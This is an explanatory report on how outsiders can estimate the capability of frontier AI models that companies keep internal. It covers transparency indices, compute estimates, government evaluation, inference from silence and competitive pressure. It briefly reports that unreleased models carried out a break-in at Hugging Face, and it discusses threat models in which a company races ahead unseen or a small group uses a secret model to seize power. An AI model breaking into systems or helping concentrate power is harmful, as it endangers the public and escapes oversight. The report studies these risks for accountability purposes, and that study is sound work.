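# Can outsiders measure frontier AI capability when the strongest models stay inside the companies?

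## What there is to observe, and who is trying to see it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at any given time. Training one is so expensive that only a few companies do it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies make money by selling access to their models, so until recently outsiders could try something close to the best of them. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Mills's sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, including one over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good.

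Frontier capability has therefore become harder for outsiders to check. The term means what the most capable models in existence can do, whether or not they have been released. An outsider is anyone without access to a company's internal models: the public, most researchers and, by default, governments.

### Why companies keep models to themselves

In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the first full statement of the problem, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be in use, so a model that engineers have built but not yet started using does not count.

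An unreleased model is one that outsiders cannot use, though they may know about it. It is also undisclosed if the company has not announced that it exists. Anthropic's "Model 2" was undisclosed until August 2026, when the company revealed in a risk report that its staff were using the model heavily and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" of models that it does not intend to release, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those deserve attention.

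Some of the delay before a release is ordinary. Stix and colleagues reviewed the little public information available in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, the company already had a model as capable.

A company may also delay releasing a model because it is dangerous, but an unreleased model can still be quite well documented. In April 2026 Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release but described it at length in a public *System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that by late May the company believed its safeguards had improved enough to offer models with comparable hacking skills to all customers.

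The commercial reasons for keeping a model internal are less reassuring, because better safeguards do not remove them. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do their work could be worth more inside the company than on the market. Selling it would also let competitors use it. If the leading company can use its lead to get further ahead, it has a strong reason to keep the model internal and its existence secret.

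In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 internal because it specialised the model for internal tasks, thought it too dangerous to sell, or worried that selling it would speed up other developers. All of these reasons are compatible with what Anthropic has published, so it is hard to tell from outside which applies.

### How outsiders used to find out

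While companies released their best models, outsiders measured capability mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone with access to a model could run one and compare the results. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Anthropic also keeps its own internal version of the index, according to a correction in the Mythos system card. The index can therefore still be used on unreleased models, but the company runs it and chooses which scores to share.

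METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure called the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Evaluators must be able to run the model to measure this too. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are getting harder to measure.

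Outsiders also read the companies' technical papers, which described how a model worked and how its makers had trained it. With these details, they could estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into a model, by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each could perform per second, the length of training in seconds, and the fraction of the chips' capacity that did useful work. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of capacity, give about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, so outsiders used the estimate as an indirect measure (a proxy) of capability.

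Stix and colleagues think these methods worked fairly well because, over the previous decade, progress was visible and regular enough for people to extrapolate and prepare. Public releases also generated information without anyone having to organise its collection. Kwon and Casper list user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. They contend that internal deployment produces none of these, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose.

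By the end of 2026, that last claim looks slightly too strong. Mills points out that unreleased models have become visible through what they do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The companies chose to show those results, but unreleased models were also responsible for a break-in that the companies did not choose to advertise, at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Feats like these set a minimum for any estimate of capability, but they reveal little about how reliably a model performs, what each success cost, or what else the model can do.

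### Existence, capability, use and lead

An outsider might want to know whether a model exists, what it can do, how much its owner uses it, or how far it puts the owner ahead of rivals. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Inside a company, the question of whether a particular model exists may not have a yes-or-no answer. Kwon and Casper observe that customers push companies towards numbered, stable versions, whereas engineers can continually retrain an internal system and connect it to other systems. It may then be unclear how many models the company has.

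Even the people who built a model may be unsure what it can do. Axios reported that Anthropic found Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks but was less confident than before in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Some of what outsiders are missing is therefore unknown to the company too, and they would not find it even with full access to the company's files.

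The amount of use matters because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A model that writes most of the company's code changes much more than a slightly stronger one that a few researchers consult occasionally. Some evidence of this use is public. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, pointed to data on OpenAI's soaring internal spending on AI coding. Spending is a reasonable proxy for how much work the models do, though the total doesn't show which models do it.

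The hidden lead is the gap, in months or in capability, between a company's best internal model and the best released model. Estimates of it vary widely. A company's lead over its rivals is even harder to establish, because the rivals have internal models too, and companies are largely outsiders to one another. Anthropic's management could know everything about Model 2 and still be wrong about whether the company was ahead of OpenAI.

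### The public, the evaluators and the governments

The public sees what companies publish and what journalists uncover. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published some months before Apollo's report, explains why this matters. If a company develops a powerful model in secret and announces it only on release, it has exposed people to the risks of theft, misuse and accidents without their knowledge or consent. Ignorance can also do harm directly. People who don't know that image generators can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene are easy to fool, because they haven't learned to distrust such pictures.

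Independent evaluators see more when companies let them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023. METR worked in partnership with the developers on twelve. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and anyone can download those models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Evaluators can test a released model without its developer's approval, but they need an invitation to test an unreleased one.

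Companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer. But what evaluators learn may not be made public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company, opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers. The public could read METR's main conclusions about risk but could not check much of the evidence behind them.

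Governments are outsiders at first, but they can ask for more than anyone else and can compel it where the law gives them the power. The United States currently relies mostly on requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The order also asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the report warns of gaps if major developers decline. There may be another gap for models that never leave the company, because nothing would require the 30-day period to begin.

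A single model can look quite different from these positions. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government. The public learned that the models existed and roughly what they had achieved, but the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies made their findings within "recent months", which hints that neither is far ahead in this field, but outsiders would need the exact dates to compare the two with more confidence.

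### Concentration, and why it matters here

Concentration is how unequally frontier capability is distributed among the organisations that have it. Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. Four equal firms score 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. If one of the four holds 70% and the others 10% each, the score is 5,200. Someone who could see only released models might count four equal firms when the internal models would give a score closer to 5,200. Shares of capability are also harder to calculate than shares of sales, which are measured in dollars, because capability has no agreed unit and the score depends on the unit chosen.

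A hidden imbalance matters because it may grow. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a rough calculation. Suppose that better methods ordinarily make training three times as efficient each year, so that after a year the same performance takes a third of the compute. A company then uses an internal model in its own research and gets a ninefold improvement a year instead. It makes an ordinary year's threefold gain in six months, and another threefold gain in the next six. That is twice the ordinary speed, although Stix and colleagues describe it as a tripling of the rate. After twelve months, a rival that started level and kept to the old pace would be a full ordinary year behind.

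In 2025 this was hypothetical. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's autumn study as finding that capabilities were by then advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. This makes the assumed speed seem less far-fetched, but it does not confirm the calculation, because the study measured capability rather than training efficiency. Nor does it show that one company is pulling ahead, since rivals may be speeding up in the same way.

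Stix and colleagues worry most about what happens if nobody outside notices a company's progress. Large hardware purchases have been a useful sign that a company was about to advance. If the gains come almost entirely from better software, that sign disappears, and a company could improve its models very rapidly with no external warning. Research that needs ever more chips for its experiments would still leave traces. A company that advanced unnoticed might use AI workers, which it can copy at will, to outcompete firms in almost any industry, faster than regulators could respond. A small group with private access to the strongest model might even attempt a coup, which has historically required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. By the time others understood what had happened, they might have little power to reverse it.

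The public has already received late notice in a milder case. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded, using non-public data, that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but the public did not hear METR's assessment until almost four months after 15 July.

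People disagree about what could replace direct observation. Some expect competition to bring the strongest models into the open, because companies need customers to pay for the next generation. Others would infer capability from chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide. Some look to financial markets and company filings, reasoning that investors have money at stake. Others would rely on insiders, and on what hiring, departures and whistleblowers reveal. Some want laws requiring companies to report on the models they use internally. METR favours regular access for independent evaluators, who would examine the models inside the companies and tell the public what they can. Others argue that this knowledge should belong to the state alone, as under the American "born secret" doctrine, by which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever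 produces it.

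## What has stopped being published, and what silence can reveal

The technical papers that outsiders relied on used to be detailed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), its architecture, the amount of training text (300 billion tokens, or fragments of words) and the training compute (about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP). Readers could check the compute figure against the others, because training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup>. In 2022 Google published similar details for PaLM, a model three times as large.

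OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* covered the model's exam results at length but left out its size, hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Two months later, Google withheld the size of its new model, PaLM 2.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have counted what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 pieces of information that a company could publish about its flagship model and awards a point for each one it discloses adequately. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two people score every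 item separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. Each company then sees its score and can correct it or disclose more, which added almost ten points to the average.

| Edition | Average score | Highest score | Companies scored | Companies that wrote their own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | 10 | 0 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | 14 | 14 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | 13 | 7 |

Some of the fall between 2024 and 2025 comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the rest stricter. They also added companies they had not scored before, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14. The 2024 average was also unusually high because companies were writing their own reports for the first time, and each disclosed an average of 16.6 items that it had never made public.

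Comparing each company's score with its own earlier score avoids the problem of a changing sample, but not that of changes in the items scored. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five.

Two other signs that companies are disclosing less do not depend on how anyone scored the items. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers asked 19 companies for a report in 2024, and 14 agreed. In 2025 they asked 23, and seven agreed.

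Companies are most secretive about training data. On average they disclosed 15% of the items on what the data contained, 25% of those on how much people used the model and for what, and 26% of those on compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models. Companies were much more willing to publish test results. Twelve of the 13 did, but only two supplied the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model that has already seen the answers can score well without being very capable.

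The index also covers only released models. IBM earned its record 95 points for a model that it estimated had cost about $10 million in total, which is very little by frontier standards. A company could match that score and still reveal nothing about a stronger model it kept for its own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on models that do important work inside the companies that develop them. Companies have published only fragments. For example, Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among its staff from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI mentioned that researchers had used its coding model Codex to debug the training of later versions.

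### Missing compute figures and fewer papers

Only two of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, IBM and the business software firm Writer, published how much compute they used in their model's final training run. Neither competes at the frontier. Wan and colleagues note that developers are least open about the models that probably took the most compute.

Epoch AI tries to fill the gap with its own compute estimates for models trained on more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and it labels how reliable each one is. Its figure for xAI's Grok-2 is "high-precision" because xAI and its owner Elon Musk had disclosed enough about the hardware and the training time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are "low-precision". Epoch inferred the figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores. It classed GPT-4.1 as above the threshold partly because the model outperformed GPT-4.5.

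Working backwards from a model's test results to its compute is reasonable for filling in a table, but the resulting figure can't then serve as independent evidence of what the model can do. The method also fails for an unreleased model, which has no public test results. Estimates based on chips and electricity don't depend on test results, though they have other weaknesses.

Industry's share of papers at academic AI conferences has fallen too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracks five conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with an industry author has declined notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded 0.6% of papers at leading conferences in 1998 and 9% in 2022, but that the share had been falling since 2020. Neither series reaches the period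 when the strongest models stayed inside the companies. Some of the missing papers may have appeared elsewhere, such as on company websites.

More direct evidence of delay comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A delay of that length matters little for the historical record, but it would hide most of what a competitor or a regulator wanted to know.

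Published papers may not be typical of the research companies do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that companies can review work before publication and release only the favourable results, and that outsiders can rarely detect this without internal records. An outsider who counts papers may therefore misjudge how much research companies are doing and what it has found.

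### The halt to US government evaluation reports

A government can test models that the public cannot and publish what it finds. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, had this job. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026, and its work was to include evaluating models before release.

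On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials meant the pause to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones.

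CAISI did publish again at least once, on 23 July, when its parent agency, NIST, posted *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This was a joint study with the British government's AI Security Institute of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of its tests measured whether models could turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the study did not name. Readers could tell from that average that the American group was well ahead of Kimi K3, but not which American company led or by how much.

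This seems to have been an exception. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, describes a unit that had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it might bring the unit more prominence and money.

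The government has also kept its testing method secret. On 4 August the White House went over its new framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still secret in September. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to hand over key documents anyway.

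### Flyorov's inference from missing papers

Secrecy can be a clue, and the best-known example comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything striking them. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to a library there to see how foreign scientists had responded. The journals contained no response and no new American papers on nuclear fission, and many of the leading researchers had stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on fission in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build its own bomb.

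His reasoning depended on knowing how much physicists had published before. They had discovered fission at the end of 1938, and a review written a year later covered nearly a hundred papers. At anything like that rate, a long gap in publication could not be chance.

He then had to rule out innocent explanations. The journals had reached him in Voronezh, so wartime delivery problems couldn't explain the missing papers. Physicists were unlikely to have lost interest, because the subject was new, full of open questions and possibly of enormous military importance. The most serious alternative was that the war had moved them to other work, and many American physicists had in fact gone to work on radar. But it would be surprising if all of them had dropped fission at once, including those with results ready to publish.

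The strength of such an inference depends on how much more likely the silence is if there is a secret programme than if there isn't. Suppose Flyorov initially gave a secret programme a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the journals had a 90% chance of falling silent if the programme existed and a 5% chance if it didn't. The silence would then be 18 times as likely with a programme as without one, which would raise the odds to 18 to 4, or a probability of about 82%. These numbers are invented, but the silence would be evidence of a programme under any plausible choice of numbers.

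Flyorov was right about the secrecy. American physicists had started withholding fission papers in 1940, largely because they feared helping Germany build a bomb. The US Army took charge of the bomb project only in the summer of 1942, after Flyorov had written to Stalin. The missing papers were good evidence that the Americans took a bomb seriously, but poor evidence of how close they were to having one. Besides the journals, the Soviet government had reports from spies in Britain.

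### Whether the inference works for AI

AI companies have too many ordinary reasons to keep quiet for their silence to reveal much about how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones. Charnock and colleagues list several. If a company revealed how it divided its compute, competitors might learn of a new training run long before release, or rush to use more AI in their own research. Descriptions of how staff use a model could give away valuable methods, and admitting that the model works with little supervision could attract regulators. All of these reasons would apply even to a company whose best internal model is only slightly better than its released one.

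Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has made a large unannounced advance, and that it would keep its training details secret with 95% probability after such an advance and 90% without one. Its secrecy then raises the estimated chance of an advance only from 20% to 21%.

Events in 2023 suggest that a company's silence is not a reliable sign that it has a lead. OpenAI stopped publishing training details when it had the strongest model, and Google did the same two months later with a weaker one. In the 2025 index, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero for disclosing what went into their models, though neither was thought to be ahead of OpenAI or Google.

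Silence can also be a sign of weakness. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who says nothing about quality, because a seller with good news would share it. AI companies do advertise good test results, so a missing score for a released model may well be a bad one. This argument is weaker for a model that the company doesn't intend to sell, so an outsider has to know why a company would want to publish a result before drawing any conclusion from its silence.

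The silence of AI companies is even harder to interpret because it set in gradually. Flyorov could compare the journals before and after a fairly clear break, but AI companies stopped disclosing different things in different years, so outsiders have no single date to use for such a comparison. Even a sudden gap can be ambiguous, because a company that stops reporting a benchmark may have had an alarming result, or its models may have become so good that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

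The halt at CAISI was more abrupt, but outsiders would have struggled to detect it from the missing reports alone. Budd's letter cites two evaluations of DeepSeek's models, published seven months apart. If reports normally came that rarely, a gap of several months would not have looked strange. People learned of the halt because someone told a journalist. The government then published results for a Chinese model but left the American models unnamed, so it probably stayed silent because it had decided to treat American capabilities as sensitive, however strong or weak they are.

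An inference like Flyorov's can show at most that a secret programme exists, and outsiders already know that the leading AI companies have unreleased models.

Outsiders could learn more from silence if companies committed to a reporting schedule. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for their internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Outsiders would then notice a missed report within three months, and the company would have to explain it. Visible redactions, like those in METR's study of Anthropic, also help because readers can at least see that evidence is missing.

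## The case that competition will bring the strongest models into the open

If competition soon forces companies to release their strongest models, outsiders don't need to guess what a company's silence means. On this view, a company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales and risks falling behind within weeks, while its knowledge leaks to rivals anyway. Any lead held by an unreleased model is therefore short, and the best released models remain a fair guide to frontier capability.

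### The cost of holding back

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it put its coding agent, Claude Code, on general release in May 2025. If a stronger model would raise sales of that size by 10% (an invented figure), each month of delay in releasing it would cost about $540 million in revenue.

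Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success at a fraction of the price. A company that let its own products stagnate would soon be charging a premium for something customers could get almost free.

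The leading companies have also been close in capability. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook it 23 days later. Google regained the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and held it for 14 days. The margins were small enough to be measurement error, which also suggests that no company had released a model its rivals couldn't match. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* describes OpenAI as "racing intensely" with Anthropic. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 46.8%.

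The release dates in Epoch's data show how often each company brings out a new leading model:

| Company | Models counted | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 | 52 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 82 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash | 91 days |

Releases have become much more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues put the average interval between releases at 213 days up to 2024, 120 days in the next period and 51 days in the current one.

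Frequent releases regularly give outsiders new models to test, but they don't limit how far a company's best internal model can be ahead of its public ones. A company could release a model every seven weeks and always choose one that was a year behind its best.

The time between the end of training and release is more informative. Cloutier and colleagues give 218 days for GPT-4, slightly more than the six months that Stix and colleagues reported. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026 and count 114 days until the company released Fable. Both delays are well under a year, but figures like these omit every model that a company never releases.

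### How capability spreads between companies

Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. Ilya Sutskever led the work behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, then left and in 2024 co-founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Another co-founder, Daniel Gross, moved to Meta a year later. Researchers like these can help a new employer without copying any files, because knowing which of 50 ideas worked can save it from testing the other 49, whether or not the resulting model has been released.

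Capability also spreads through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than working out independently how to get such answers, but it is less useful for overtaking the stronger model, because the copied answers are only as good as the model that wrote them.

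Cloutier and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which "nothing stays secret forever". One company makes a research advance, builds it into a model and jumps ahead. Its rivals then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap.

But much of this cycle starts only when the company releases the model. Until then, rivals can't query the model to distil it or study it as a product. Departing staff may still take the main idea to a competitor, but the competitor then has to make it work without examples to copy.

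### Epoch AI's measure of the open-weight lag

The best numbers on how fast rivals catch up come from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index.

Epoch calculated a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. If the open-weight model beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up with that leader.

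This test is lenient, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. It beat GPT-5 (150.0), released the previous August, but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November. On scores alone, it was at least five months behind when it was released.

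The lag may be growing. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. More specialised tests show larger lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Cloutier and colleagues report that open-weight models are catching up faster. These models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current period. These findings are compatible with Epoch's, because Epoch measures the gap to the leading model, which keeps changing, while Cloutier and colleagues measure the time taken to match a fixed one. Their result also depends on which model is chosen. Open-weight models took six months to match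 GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests.

Both studies may overstate the capability of open-weight models. Epoch says these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

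Both studies compare only released models with each other, which is a more serious limitation for the question of hidden capability. If every closed company sold models six months behind its best, Epoch would still measure a lag of four months, although open-weight models would really be ten months behind the frontier. Epoch acknowledges that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and it can score only models with enough public test results. Its data include Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", marked as unreleased, with no score. The four-month figure is good evidence that a company can't keep a released capability to itself for long, but it provides almost no information about how long the company had the capability before releasing it.

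### Why a company might hold back anyway

Stix and colleagues thought companies might keep strong models internal because the models are useful for AI research. OpenAI now tries to measure that usefulness. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company reported that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an index of how much a model can contribute to building its successors. OpenAI still released GPT-5.6. A company's own researchers can keep using a model after it goes on sale, so the model's research value is a reason to withhold it only if selling it hurts the company in some other way.

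Serving a model to customers uses computing capacity that could go to research. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI's rivals had less compute available for research than their fundraising suggested, because they used much of their compute to serve customers. He said they also needed engineers, salespeople and researchers to work on product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, well above the $3 billion SSI had then raised in total. That is a good reason to doubt that SSI could match OpenAI's research, but OpenAI still has to divide its chips between customers and experiments, and the largest models generally need the most chips to serve.

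The other drawback of selling access to a model is that rivals can use it too. If competitors can distil a model and match it within about five months, a company may prefer to use the model privately first and release it later. Large revenues make this delay easier to afford. With the invented figures above, holding a model back for six months would cost about $3.2 billion in sales. The company would recover all of that if private use of the model then raised its revenue by 5% for a year.

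Safety concerns can also delay a release. Competition may have helped keep Anthropic's delay with Mythos Preview short, but a company that withholds a model risks losing customers only if a rival offers a stronger product. If all the leading companies run into the same safety problem, as doubts among staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggest they might, they can all withhold their best models without that risk.

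Finally, a company can earn money from a model without letting outsiders use it, by selling finished software, drug candidates or security audits that the model produced. Competition would still push the company to use its best model, but no longer to release it. Rivals would also have far less output to train their own models on. Buyers could judge the product, but they wouldn't know how many attempts it took or how much people had helped.

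### Safe Superintelligence

SSI has gone furthest in avoiding the market. When Sutskever and two colleagues announced the company in June 2024, they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

Investors have put $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence (SSI), or about $160 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expected the Nvidia deal to give it ten times as much compute within 12 months.

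Pressure to release something did build. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said that a first model was days away, but no launch followed. FutureSearch (2026) reported that by 14 November SSI had gone 29 months without releasing a model, product, paper or public demonstration, and gave the company a 5% chance of releasing or announcing any of these before the end of the year.

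SSI therefore shows that an AI company can survive for more than two years without customers. It is much weaker evidence that a company can stay at the frontier without them. Since May 2025, Anthropic's revenue rate has risen by enough to bring in more than SSI's total funding every seven weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether SSI has a strong model, a promising idea or neither.

Nvidia invested in SSI after gaining "rare access" to its research, according to the companies' joint announcement (NVIDIA (2026)), so it knows more than the public does. SSI had to reveal something to compete for money and chips, but it could do so in private. Nvidia's approval is also hard to interpret, because it sells the chips that SSI will need. Globes suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying them.

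Sutskever has become less sure of the original plan. He told Patel that staying out of the market's "rat race" spares a company difficult trade-offs, but that people need to see powerful AI because essays can't convey what it is like. He expected even a "straight shot" to superintelligence to involve gradual release. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became more reliable largely because people used them and engineers fixed the failures. A company that tests a model only on its own staff misses much of that experience. These are reasons for SSI to release something eventually, but not by any particular date.

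### What would count against each side

If a company kept a much stronger model internal for a year or more without losing customers or falling behind, that would be strong evidence against the competition view. Anthropic's Model 2 could become such a case. A series of successful products from a model that nobody outside the company could use would also count against the view, even if the company's revenue kept growing.

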